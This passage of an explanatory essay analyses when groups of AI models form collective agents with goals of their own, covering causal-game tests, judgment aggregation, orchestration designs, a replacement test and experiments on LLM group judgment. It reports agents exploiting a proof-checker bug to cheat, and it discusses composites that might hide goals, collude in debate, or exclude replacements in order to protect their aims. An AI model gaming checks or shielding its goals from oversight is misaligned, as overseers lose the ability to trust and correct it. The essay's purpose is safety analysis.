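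A causal game is a diagram of such a situation that shows decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. Each of these follows a rule, called its mechanism. For a decision, the mechanism is the policy of whoever makes it, and for a chance event, it is the set of probabilities. Permanently changing the ice and letting the mouse adapt shows whether its policy depends on where its actions lead, whereas pushing the mouse to the left once reveals little about its goals.

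Jørgensen and colleagues combine causal games with a rationality relation. For every possible setting of the other mechanisms, this relation specifies which policies would be rational for a player with a given goal. They mostly use best response, under which a policy is rational if no other policy would do better while everything else, including the other players' policies, stays fixed.

Suppose engineers suspect that the patch composite's goal is to minimise expected losses. Leaving the hole open costs the company 10, and a release that breaks something costs 40. If a patch is certain to close the hole but has a 20% chance of breaking something, releasing it has an expected cost of 8, so the composite should release it. The engineers then tell the composite that a release that breaks something will cost 80. The expected cost rises to 16, so the composite should hold the patch back. If it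 releases the patch both times, it is not pursuing that goal, or at least not rationally.

The choice of goal matters because any behaviour is rational for an agent that values all outcomes equally, as noted in the previous section. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°.

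Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two contexts. This excludes the broken thermostat, but a composite that changed its release policy whenever the company renamed a server would still qualify. Any policy the composite followed would also be rational if its goal were indifference between all outcomes. The test is therefore informative only if the proposed goal rules out some behaviour that the composite could have shown.

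### Replacing several decision-makers with one

Jørgensen and colleagues test whether a group is an agent by comparing two models of it. The detailed model contains all the members, each with a policy and a goal. The simple model replaces them with a single decision-maker. One translation turns the members' actions into the group's action, and another turns changes in the detailed model into changes in the simple one.

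To test whether the simple model is a valid abstraction, an experimenter changes something in the detailed model, lets the members adapt, and translates their behavior into the simple model's terms. The result must always match what the single decision-maker does after adapting to a translated version of the same change. A "strong" abstraction also requires every possible change in the simple model to correspond to some change in the detailed one. The group counts as a collective agent if the decision-maker in a valid simple model responds rationally to some goal.

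This test is close to Dennett's intentional stance, except that the predictions must still hold under interventions. It does not require the members to share intentions or to know that they belong to a group. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures synergy instead, but parts can complement each other without the whole having a goal.

### An actor and a critic

The actor-critic design described earlier, in which an actor follows a critic's predictions of reward, passes this test. Suppose the actor is deciding whether to release a patch. Releasing it leaves customers secure 80% of the time, and holding it back leaves them secure 30% of the time. The probability of reward is 90% if customers are secure and 20% if they are not.

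The critic's penalty is the square of its error, so its best prediction for an option is that option's expected reward. This is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for releasing the patch and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for holding it back. The actor's payoff is the critic's prediction for the option the actor chooses, so the actor releases the patch. The table shows the results when an experimenter changes the situation and both parts adapt.

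| Change | Prediction for release | Prediction for hold | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.41 | release |
| Release leaves customers secure only 10% of the time | 0.27 | 0.41 | hold |
| Reward has probability 10% if customers are secure, 90% if not | 0.26 | 0.66 | hold |

A single decision-maker that maximised expected reward would make the same choice as the pair in every row. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities in a model of this form. The last row also shows that the pair's goal is reward rather than security, since it leaves customers exposed when doing so earns more reward.

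Neither the actor nor the critic has that goal. If the experimenter changed the effects of a release but froze the critic's predictions, the actor would keep releasing patches. The critic does respond to the change, but it is scored only on accuracy, so it does as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

How an analyst models the pair can therefore affect a safety assessment. Kenton and colleagues describe an apparently reasonable model in which only the critic is an agent. An analyst using it would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, when in fact it is trying to influence both. They suggested that modelling the pair as a single agent would be coarser but accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this is a valid abstraction.

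The proof relies on the critic being right about both options, including the one the actor does not choose. Suppose the critic wrongly predicted 0 for release and correctly predicted 0.41 for holding back. The actor would hold the patch back, so nothing would expose the critic's mistake, and neither part could do better by changing alone. The pair would get 0.41 when release would have given 0.76. Jørgensen and colleagues' model excludes this outcome by giving the critic correct predictions for both options. A real pair would need a way to discover the mistake, such as having the actor occasionally try the option with the lower prediction.

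### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two agents can fall into the same kind of trap even if they have the same goal. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two agents could be components that exchange files, where 0 is an old format and 1 is a better new one. If both use the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, because mismatched formats have a payoff of zero. A single agent controlling both would always choose the new format. The detailed model, with two agents, therefore has two stable outcomes, while the simple model, with a single agent, has one, so the simple model is not a valid abstraction. Raising the payoff for the new format from 2 to 1,000 would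 not fix this, because the pair could still stay with the old one.

The pair is a collective agent under a different notion of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues define first-mover rationality, in which an agent chooses on the assumption that the others will then adapt to its choice. Each component picks the new format, expecting the other to follow, so together they act like one agent maximising the shared payoff. Jørgensen and colleagues think the choice of rationality concept may be particularly important for AI agents, which may interact with copies of themselves or have access to one another's parameters. For example, two copies of one model might both choose the new format because each expects the other to reason as it does, while two unrelated models with the same goal might not.

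Kenton and colleagues' own procedure makes the opposite mistake. It groups decisions by the payoffs they serve, so it treats a robot and the human it assists as one agent when both have the same payoff. They acknowledge this error and leave it for future work to fix. An engineer could easily make the same error about a composite whose components are all prompted with the same goal.

### Ruling out a collective agent

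Being able to show that a composite is not an agent would be useful for safety. Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16 says that no strong abstraction can make a group a non-trivial agent if the components behind its decision have policies that respond to nothing and the simple model preserves every distinction between inputs in the detailed model.

The proof starts with any two situations in the simple model, which correspond to two situations in the detailed one. The components follow the same policies in both, so they respond to any given input in the same way. The group therefore does too, which means its policy never changes.

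Three fixed scripts that check patches approve some and reject others because the patches differ, but they would apply the same standards even if a broken release became ten times as expensive.

The condition about inputs matters because a simple model that doesn't distinguish between inputs can make a fixed policy look adaptive. Suppose the scripts release a patch after a green test report and hold it back after a red one, but the model records only that a report arrived. If the share of green reports fell from 90% to 10%, the scripts would seem to become far more cautious, although their policy had not changed.

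Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could support safety methods that rely on AI systems opposing one another. A debate between two models, for example, may fail as a safeguard if they collude. But it is unclear when Proposition 16 applies to language models. It applies if an engineer describes a deployed model's policy as fixed, because its weights usually are, and treats everything in its prompt as input. It does not apply if the engineer instead says that telling the model about the cost of a broken release changes its policy for judging patches.

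*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a similar criticism of Kenton and colleagues' method, which does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and the method finds an agent only in the version with them. For a composite of language models, the version with mechanisms seems the safer choice. People worry that a system with a hidden goal will act differently once it learns that the stakes have changed, and an engineer who classifies all such learning as "input" could make the composite harmless by definition.

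### A simulation of voting countries

Exact abstractions are probably rare outside small examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version in a simulation. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and between 99 and 412 each, vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. Everyone benefits from some pollution at home, and everyone suffers from the total.

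The experimenters reduce a by different amounts for different citizens, as taxes or campaigns might, and calculate the pollution levels that result once all the countries have adjusted to one another. In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learns from 1,000 examples how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences, and the experimenters test it on 500 new examples. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the change.

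Three voting rules were tried. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country.

| Voting rule | Average error of the simple model | Average error of the baseline | Change in error |
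|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | down 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | down 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | up 9.3% |

The first result follows almost entirely from the set-up. The sum of utility functions of this form has the same form, so under the first mechanism each country is exactly the kind of agent the simple model describes. The remaining error measures how well the network learned.

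Median voting is a better test, because a country's median vote isn't guaranteed to behave like a single agent with this kind of utility. But the simulation leaves out what makes group agency difficult. Each country's citizens vote on one number, and each citizen likes a level less the further it is from their single favourite, so majorities cannot form a cycle. The discursive dilemma cannot arise either, because the citizens don't vote on connected questions. Median voting might do much worse if the countries also had to vote on energy use and economic growth.

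The countries in the random dictator result may still have goals. Once the lottery has picked a citizen, the country behaves exactly like an agent with that citizen's preferences. The simple model fails because it has to predict the country's behavior without information about who won. Similarly, a composite that gave each patch to a randomly chosen component might pursue a clear goal every time, but the goal would change from patch to patch.

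### How easily a group can pass

The translation between the two models can do too much of the work. In the simulation, a country's pollution in the simple model is

q = α/2 − δQ,

where α represents how much the country favours pollution and δ how strongly it reacts to the world total. The experimenters estimate δ beforehand, but the network can set α to any value. Suppose δ is 0.4. If a country pollutes 3 units when the world total is 10, an α of 14 makes that choice rational. If it pollutes 5 units when the total is 12, an α of 19.6 does the same. Some value of α will fit any result.

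The network also receives the changes to every citizen in every country before it sets α, so in principle it could make any deterministic voting rule look rational, even one that raised pollution whenever citizens wanted less. A low error therefore shows only that the rule is regular enough for the network to learn, not that the country has a goal. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens, so the country's reactions to its neighbours would have to follow from one stable set of preferences.

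Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have run into the same difficulty. They often try to show that a network carries out an algorithm by mapping its internal states to the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, such maps perfectly matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for a task the models could not do.

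Sutter and colleagues' proof does not cover causal games, but their warning seems to carry over. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately put few general restrictions on the translation of interventions because they think any further limits should come from the application. Anyone who applies their test to a composite should therefore decide how complicated the translation may be before looking at the results. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as a model trained, so a translation's simplicity may itself be evidence.

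Whether a composite counts as an agent also depends on how an observer describes it, and Abel and colleagues argue that this is true of agency in general. The observer has to choose where the system ends, which variables count as causes of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For the patch composite, one such choice is whether to include the engineers who rewrite its prompts every week. If they are included, the system adapts to almost anything, but otherwise it may not adapt at all.

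*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. The objection seems too strong. The observer chooses the boundary and the variables, but once those are fixed, whether a model with one decision-maker predicts the system's behavior is a matter of fact.

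The test also has practical gaps. It describes situations in which every policy has stopped changing, but components that keep learning from one another can cycle through policies without settling, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not capture this. They would allow looser notions of rationality for agents that are only roughly optimal. How much error to tolerate is then a matter of judgment, and the simulation has no cut-off above which a country counts as an agent.

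A composite can pass even a strict version of the test without having an irreducible goal in any of the senses distinguished earlier. If the orchestration copies model A and A is rational, a simple model with one decision-maker will predict the composite perfectly, and the goal in that model will be A's. The test can identify a goal that predicts the composite's behavior, but an engineer would still have to compare that goal with the components' goals. This is easy for the actor and critic, because their designers wrote down both payoffs and neither is the reward. For three language models, the engineer would first have to find out what each of them is pursuing.

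## Which orchestration designs give an AI composite its own goals

It is hard to find out what goals each language model in a composite has, but engineers know how they connected the models. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that engineers can coordinate the same agents through different architectures. If List and Pettit are right that a group's attitudes depend on its procedures, the same models could have a group goal under one design but not under another. List and Pettit did not classify AI designs, so any such classification is an inference from their theory.

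A design without votes can still be an aggregation rule. Dietrich and List apply the term even to the informal way a group of animals chooses a direction as its members start to move. For each design, one can ask whether the composite's judgments are coherent whatever its components think. One can also ask whether an observer could infer those judgments from any one component, or from the components' views on the same question. If neither is possible, the composite's judgments are irreducible.

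### When one component has the last word

*AgentCDM*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, sorts the decision methods of language-model groups into "dictatorial" and voting-based ones. In a dictatorial method, which is a simple orchestrator-worker design, several agents answer a query separately, and a decision agent reads their answers before giving the final one. This isn't a dictatorship in the theorems' sense, because the other agents' answers can change the decision agent's final answer. They may even make it worse. On a broad test of knowledge, Mistral-7B scored 59.4% alone and 50.9% in this arrangement.

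An orchestrator is still close to a dictator. If C orchestrates the patch decision, whatever C concludes after reading A's and B's reports becomes the composite's judgment. That judgment is as coherent as C's own, and an observer can infer the composite's goals from C's. The reports affect what C believes about the patch, but test results rarely change C's goals.

The exception is an orchestrator that has to accept every report as given. It then contributes only the last step of the reasoning, and the workers' findings largely settle the outcome. Two composites can have the same structure even if one orchestrator ignores its workers and the other always defers to them. Fan and colleagues distinguish a system's fixed presets, such as its organisational structure, from what happens while it runs, such as how much information its messages carry.

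A router sends each request to one component and returns that component's answer. If every question about a patch goes to the same model, the answers are as coherent as that model's own. If the questions go to different models, nothing ensures that the answers are consistent. In the patch case, A accepts both that the patch fixes the flaw (P) and that it breaks nothing else (Q), B accepts only P, and C accepts only Q. A router could assign P, Q and deployment to the three models in 3³ = 27 ways, 13 of which produce answers that break the company's policy. Any goal the composite has can change with the next request, as with the random dictator in the voting simulation.

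Discussion followed by a synthesis can still leave the decision to one agent, though it looks more democratic. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), prompts instruct a representative agent to integrate all the agents' views into one coherent conclusion. In the patch case, the representative has to overrule at least one majority, and the prompts don't specify which. If it follows its own view of the patch, it is acting as an orchestrator. If the prompts instead told it to keep the majority view on P and Q and derive the decision from them, it would be carrying out premise-based voting and might announce a conclusion it would not have reached itself.

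### When the orchestration combines the answers

Having the components vote on each question makes the composite responsive to them, but it can produce the discursive dilemma. It also leaves little room for the composite to have attitudes that don't reduce to those of its components, because each of its judgments is just the majority's judgment on the same question.

If the models vote on whole sets of judgments and the most common set wins, the result is coherent and can go against the majority on deployment. But the winning set always comes from at least one of the models, so the composite never has a combination of views of its own.

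Veto gates let through only what every component accepts, so the composite's judgments are coherent and reducible to those of its components, but leave many questions open. The gates can still block many good patches. If each gate wrongly stops 5% of them, independently of the others, ten gates let through about 60% and twenty about 36%. The resulting delay is a side effect of the gates rather than a goal of the composite, like the backlog of vetoed patches described earlier.

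In some pipelines, the last model in the chain makes the decision, although it receives only what earlier models pass on. In others, specialist models each judge a separate premise and code derives the decision from their judgments, so no single model decides. Like other premise-based procedures, this design is coherent if the premises are independent, and its decisions are irreducible.

A pipeline can contain a trade-off that none of its models makes. Suppose C estimates the risk that a patch will break something, and the code releases any patch that closes the hole if the risk is below 5%. If leaving the hole open costs the company 10, this threshold makes sense only if a broken release costs 200. If a broken release really costs 40, the right threshold is 25%. The composite will hold back a patch with a 10% risk, although releasing it has an expected cost of 4 and holding it back costs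 10. C only estimates the risk, and the engineer who set the threshold may not have considered how to weigh outages against open holes.

A fixed threshold is not much of a goal, because it stays the same when the stakes change. But if the orchestration adjusts the threshold every month to reduce the company's total losses, the composite pursues low losses, much as the actor and critic pursue reward, while its models still only estimate risks.

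The last design is a shared record that binds later decisions. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a ledger of a robot team's commitments, progress, failures and reassigned tasks. A new robot reads the ledger and other shared resources before it joins the work. Newcomers can ignore a record that only informs them. But if every new decision has to fit the record, the composite's judgments stay coherent over time and depend on decisions that its current components may not have made. Suppose the three models accept P, and the company then replaces them all with newer models that reject P. A composite bound by its record would still treat P as settled.

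| Design | Are its judgments coherent? | Are they irreducible? |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with workers | Yes, if the orchestrator's are | No, unless the workers' reports settle its view |
| Router | Only among answers from the same component | No |
| Discussion, then synthesis | Yes, if the synthesis is | Only if the synthesiser follows a rule instead of its own view |
| Vote on each question | Not always | No |
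| Vote on whole answers | Yes | Only in part, because the result is always some component's own set |
| Veto gates | Yes, but many questions stay open | No |
| Specialists, with code that decides | Yes, if the premises are independent | Yes |
| Binding shared record | Yes, if every new decision has to fit it | Yes |

### The patch in three designs

An irreducible judgment may not be part of a goal. One test is what each design would do if attackers started using the security hole.

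In the first design, C orchestrates A and B but does not revise its judgments in response to their reports. In the second, B judges P, C judges Q, and code derives the decision, so the composite does not need A. In the third, all three models vote on each question as it arises, and the results bind them. The third composite's record also contains a commitment to close the hole by Friday, and the orchestration keeps assigning work until the hole is closed.

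| Design | Decision | Models in the composite that agree | If attackers start using the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| C orchestrates | Hold back | B and C | C may decide that the risk is now worth taking |
| B and C are specialists | Deploy | None | The procedure stays the same |
| A binding record | Deploy | A | The orchestration moves models from other tasks to this one |

The specialists' composite releases a patch that both of its models would hold back. The attack doesn't affect it, because B and C still answer the same factual questions and the code still combines their answers in the same way. The composite's judgment can't be reduced to its models' judgments, but it shows no sign of having a goal.

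The orchestrated composite responds to the attack in pursuit of C's goal. In the composite with the record, the response comes from the commitment and the rule for assigning work. Each model could do the task it receives without having any goal concerning Friday. The commitment works as a motivational state in List's sense, since it leads the composite to act until the world matches it, though somebody wrote that goal down.

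### Five conditions that matter together

A binding record could also give a composite a goal that nobody wrote down. Suppose the three models vote on standing policies. On Monday, A and B vote to close every known hole before the weekend. On Tuesday, A and C vote to run a full set of tests before every release. There are too few test servers to do both, so following both policies requires the composite to get servers from other teams. B and C oppose that, since each rejects one of the policies. But both policies are in the record, so the composite asks other teams for servers, and if one team refuses, it asks another.

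Only A supports this aim. If it followed from three policies, each of which passed by two votes to one with a different model against, no model would support it. The case depends on five conditions, and removing any one of them changes the result:

- The issues are connected. If there were plenty of servers, the two policies would have no bearing on other teams, and the composite could follow the majority on everything.
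- Decisions persist. If the orchestration had discarded Monday's vote by Wednesday, nothing would commit the composite to taking servers.
- The orchestration enforces consistency for the whole composite. Otherwise it could keep both policies, refuse to take servers, and fail to carry out one of the policies.
- No single component does the enforcing. If A decided how to resolve every conflict, the composite would seek servers because A was in favour, and an observer could read the aim off A. If B had that job, it would probably drop the testing policy.
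- The composite has the authority to act. If it could only make recommendations, a manager could read "take the servers" and decline.

These conditions follow from combining List and Pettit's theorems, which concern connected issues and consistency, with the requirement that an agent act on its attitudes. None of the theorems includes the conditions themselves.

The five conditions together don't guarantee an irreducible goal. Discussion might remove the conflict, or the issues might be connected so loosely that a veto rule keeps the answers consistent. The conditions aren't necessary either, since the actor and critic have an irreducible goal without voting on anything. They describe how such a goal could arise from group judgments, the process List and Pettit studied.

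### How AI components differ from human members

Committee members usually have their own opinions, but copies of one model tend to share an opinion because they have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compared the majority view after a multi-agent discussion with the underlying model's answer when asked directly, and found that the two usually matched. If a composite of such copies seems to have a goal, it most likely comes from a leaning that all the copies share. In that case, the goal is reducible to that leaning, even if the orchestration is elaborate.

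Engineers can also assign components their roles. An employee asked to argue against a proposal usually already has an opinion of it, but a model may form one only after a prompt tells it to be the critic. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, write that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial. It may come only from the prompts given to one general-purpose model, and efficiency gains often come from working in parallel. If the orchestration supplies the prompts, it partly determines what the components pursue, which makes it harder to infer the composite's goal from theirs.

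Models have no obvious claim to an equal vote. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that the properties people want from a method in law or politics need not be the ones they want in multi-agent systems. An engineer can deny a weak model a vote to improve accuracy, whereas a court can't do that to a judge. Engineers are therefore freer to choose designs close to dictatorship, which are least likely to produce an irreducible goal.

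Finally, an engineer can replace every model in a composite overnight, whereas a company's staff changes over years and new employees learn its aims from colleagues. Any goal that survives the replacement must be in the orchestration, the record or the prompts, or be one that the new models happen to share.

### A replacement test

Because parts are easy to replace, an engineer who suspects that a composite has a goal can also swap a component and see whether the goal survives. This experiment would be impractical with people. It fits List's view that a group's intention can be a cause that survives changes among the members.

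The engineer first writes down the suspected goal and how the composite would act on it in several situations, including some where the stakes change. After checking that the composite behaves as predicted, the engineer changes one thing at a time and repeats the check.

| What the engineer changes | Likely source of the goal if it disappears |
|---|---|
| One component, for a different model | That component |
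| All the components, for models from another family | A leaning shared by the original models |
| The components' prompts | The written instructions |
| The voting rule or the shared record | The orchestration |

An irreducible goal should survive most model replacements but disappear when the orchestration changes. In the server example, the engineer could replace B with another model that supports Monday's policy, or replace all three models after the votes, and the composite would still request servers. If the engineer deleted Monday's policy from the record, the composite would stop requesting them.

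The test can mislead in several ways. Replacing a model with a copy of itself shows almost nothing. Replacing one of three models with the same goal shows little more, because the other two still form a majority. A poor replacement may leave the composite unable to achieve its goal, so the engineer has to look at what the composite tries to do as well as whether it succeeds. A goal may also survive because it is in the instructions, as in the Fermat experiment.

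Some patterns, such as a daily traffic jam, persist when their parts are replaced but are not goals. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) reports that the conventions, projects and assignments of one large collective of AI agents outlasted individual agents, although the collective had no unified way of making decisions. Grinbaum does not claim that it met all the criteria for group agency. The replacement test is therefore most useful after a causal test like that of Jørgensen and colleagues has shown that the composite's behaviour is goal-directed. It can then help to locate the goal.

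The number of combinations grows quickly. With two candidate models for each of three positions, there are eight possible line-ups, and testing each under two orchestrations means testing 16 composites. For a team of 1,000 agents, an engineer could test only a sample.

A composite might also resist the test by excluding every replacement that disagreed with its recorded aims. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* raises the possibility that a community of agents could expel one of them by applying collective rules. If a composite excluded replacements in this way, the goal would survive, and the exclusions would be evidence that the composite was protecting it.

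### Consistency and control

Engineers have good reasons to enforce consistency, since a composite that declares a patch safe and then refuses to release it is useless to customers. In LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026), List says that collective intelligence does not arise automatically from involving many individuals, and that the crucial factors are the aggregation rules and the structure of the questions. But a composite that remembers its decisions, corrects contradictions and acts on the result also comes closer to meeting List and Pettit's conditions for an agent, so largely the same features that make it reliable could give it goals of its own.

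Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents had too little enforcement. The agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread to others. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Paglieri and colleagues thought the agents could have contained it if they had been able to punish cheaters or call in the experimenters. The power to punish would have made the group more reliable. It would also have been a step towards group agency, because the group would have enforced its standards on its own members. Calling in the experimenters would instead have left enforcement to people.

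An engineer can avoid some of the risk by giving up one of the five conditions, but each choice has a cost:

- Clearing the record after each patch prevents old decisions from building up into new aims, but the composite has to repeat work and may lose track of a long project, as in the early Fermat attempts.
- Requiring a person to approve each action takes away the composite's authority, but slows it down. The approval also means little if the person accepts every recommendation.
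- Letting one orchestrator resolve all conflicts makes the composite's goals easier to trace, but the composite is then only as trustworthy as that model.

The last option shows why an irreducible goal is not always the more dangerous kind. Such a goal may be easy to find in the orchestration. An engineer can read the code that combines B's and C's answers, list its output for every combination, and change it in minutes. An orchestrator's bad goal may lie in its weights, where it is much harder to find and change. A designer might therefore prefer an explicit rule that produces an irreducible goal to a single powerful model whose goals are uncertain.

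That is a good argument for short, explicit rules, but people can read a rule without understanding its effects. Anyone could see the 5% threshold in the code, yet it takes a calculation to show that it gives one broken release the same weight as 20 open holes. With a binding record, the goal depends on the rule and on every past decision. An engineer trying to explain the server requests would have to connect two policies from different days, each of which looks sensible alone.

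Training can also move a rule from the code into a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues first train a decision agent to follow a written protocol for comparing competing hypotheses with the evidence and favouring the one with the least evidence against it. They then gradually withdraw the protocol so that the model learns to reason this way unaided. Their method improved accuracy, but after training an engineer can no longer simply read or edit the rule.

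The argument also assumes that someone has access to the whole system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can change the whole system alone. The third is an open environment, where agents interact through public infrastructure without a central authority. An engineer at the software company can inspect and rewrite the patch composite's rules, but if the specialists belonged to three different firms, the engineer might not even be able to see how they reached their answers.

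### How "From AGI to ASI" expects group agents to form

Genewein and colleagues expect that group agents could become very powerful. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with at least median human ability across a very broad set of cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years. They describe four possible paths from AGI to ASI, which are larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of algorithm, AI that improves AI, and AI systems forming group agents. Several of these could happen at once.

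The argument for the group path is that many ordinary minds can achieve more than one exceptional mind. Even if individual systems stopped improving at about the human level, developers could keep running more of them. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AI instances could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 agents would become 625,000 in two years. The agents could divide problems, specialise and form structures such as fully automated corporations. Citing List and Pettit, Genewein and colleagues write that such groups may have beliefs and goals distinct from their members'.

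They expect that group agents could form by design or emerge from markets in AI services. A market would coordinate agents through prices and auctions, and each agent would respond to its own incentives. A centralised group could consist of copies of one agent that share information very quickly. Its leader could in effect talk to every member at once, so it would need fewer layers of management than a human organisation. They also suggest that pressure to specialise would make coordination necessary, and that group agency could easily emerge from that coordination.

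List and Pettit's theory gives reasons to doubt that either extreme, a centralised group of copies or a market, would often produce a group with goals of its own. A centralised group of copies would probably have the goals of its base model. A market can solve problems that none of its participants understands, but it has no procedure for making its outcomes consistent across connected issues. On this view, a market of AI agents could reach superhuman ability and still not be an agent, just as Pettit's bond market is not one.

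Researchers who judge agency by behaviour may disagree. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that a market might count as a collective agent even though its buyers and sellers have different objectives. A market that consistently behaved like one rational decision-maker could pass their test without the kind of procedure List and Pettit describe.

On either view, an automated corporation is the AI composite most likely to have an irreducible goal, because it would have specialised components, lasting records, connected decisions and the authority to act, and its owners would want it to be consistent. Whether its goals were its own would depend on how its internal conflicts were resolved. If an AI chief executive settled every dispute, the corporation would take on the executive's goals, whereas binding procedures might give it goals that no component had.

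Genewein and colleagues write that researchers do not understand emergence in multi-agent systems well, and that it is an open question whether groups of similar language models can gain much from working together. Larger groups also need more computing power and coordination, which could limit their growth. The paper's research questions include how people could steer such groups, either directly or by designing the markets in which the agents interact.

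## Experiments on group judgment in language models

Several research teams have compared the conclusions of a group of language models with those the same models reach alone. The conclusions often differ. This can happen because discussion changes the models' judgments, or because the group's decision procedure produces a judgment that most of the models still reject.

In the patch case, only model A accepts both that the patch fixes the flaw (P) and that it breaks nothing else (Q), so a vote on deployment fails by two to one. If the models talk first and A convinces B, which accepts only P, that Q is also true, the vote passes, and the group's decision matches the majority's new view on deployment. If the models instead vote separately on P and Q without any discussion, the composite also deploys the patch, but B and C remain opposed. Only this second decision is irreducible in List and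 Pettit's sense. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to ask each model for its own judgment both before and after the discussion.

### Discussion that changes members' minds

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to harm one person to benefit others. Each model first rated a set of moral dilemmas alone. Two or three copies of the model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. Finally, each copy reflected in private and gave its own rating.

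All six models rated direct, personal harm, such as pushing one person to save five others, as more acceptable in groups than alone. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.8 to 5.2, depending on the model. The effect was largest for Google's Gemma 3 and smallest for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which shifted reliably only in groups of three. Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant change for indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. Human groups also become more accepting of harm, apparently because they focus more on consequences. The models instead either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

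These are changes in the members' own judgments. The ratings come from individual copies, so a group that adopted their average would share its members' new view. The result still matters to an engineer, because they could test one copy, approve its answers and then deploy a group that gives different ones.

Some of the shift might come from extra time to think rather than from the other copies' arguments. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) separated the effect of discussion from what the agents would have concluded anyway. Shao replayed 100 human groups' discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "a vowel always has an even number on the back". For each human participant,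 Shao created an agent that began with that person's answer. All the agents ran on one DeepSeek model, in either chat mode or reasoning mode.

In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. The next table covers all 100 groups and includes a reworded puzzle with the same logic but with words such as "maple" and "lantern" in place of letters and numbers.

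| | All agree on the right answer | All agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode | 84% | 12% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% |

(The human figures are low partly because they count people who never took part as keeping their first answer.)

When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement came from discussion. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, which suggests that those agents agreed mainly because they shared a model. Neither kind of agreement gives the group a view of its own. Agreement this frequent would make the discursive dilemma rare, even when the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

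Discussion can also cause agents to drop facts that a later vote would need. *The Deliberative Illusion* gave each agent some of the facts about a news story and tracked which facts the agents still mentioned after three rounds. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the facts that mattered most to the issue, compared with 19% when the agents did not interact. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions different but did little to preserve the facts. An engineer who wants models to vote on premises therefore has a reason to collect their judgments before they talk.

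But groups of models do not always converge. *Can LLMs deliberate?* ran 1,980 discussions among five agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents' views were much less diverse than those of human groups (6.5 against 18.8 on the study's scale), but they grew further apart during discussion, while the humans' views grew closer. The agents may have diverged because these topics, unlike the card puzzle, have no correct answer.

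### Different procedures for the same judgments

Other experiments start from the members' independent judgments and change how the group combines them. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had models look for faulty steps in solutions to 200 hard mathematics problems, where human experts had already marked the errors. Each juror first listed faulty steps alone. The researchers then compared four ways of reaching a group verdict:

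- Majority voting marks a step as faulty if most jurors listed it.
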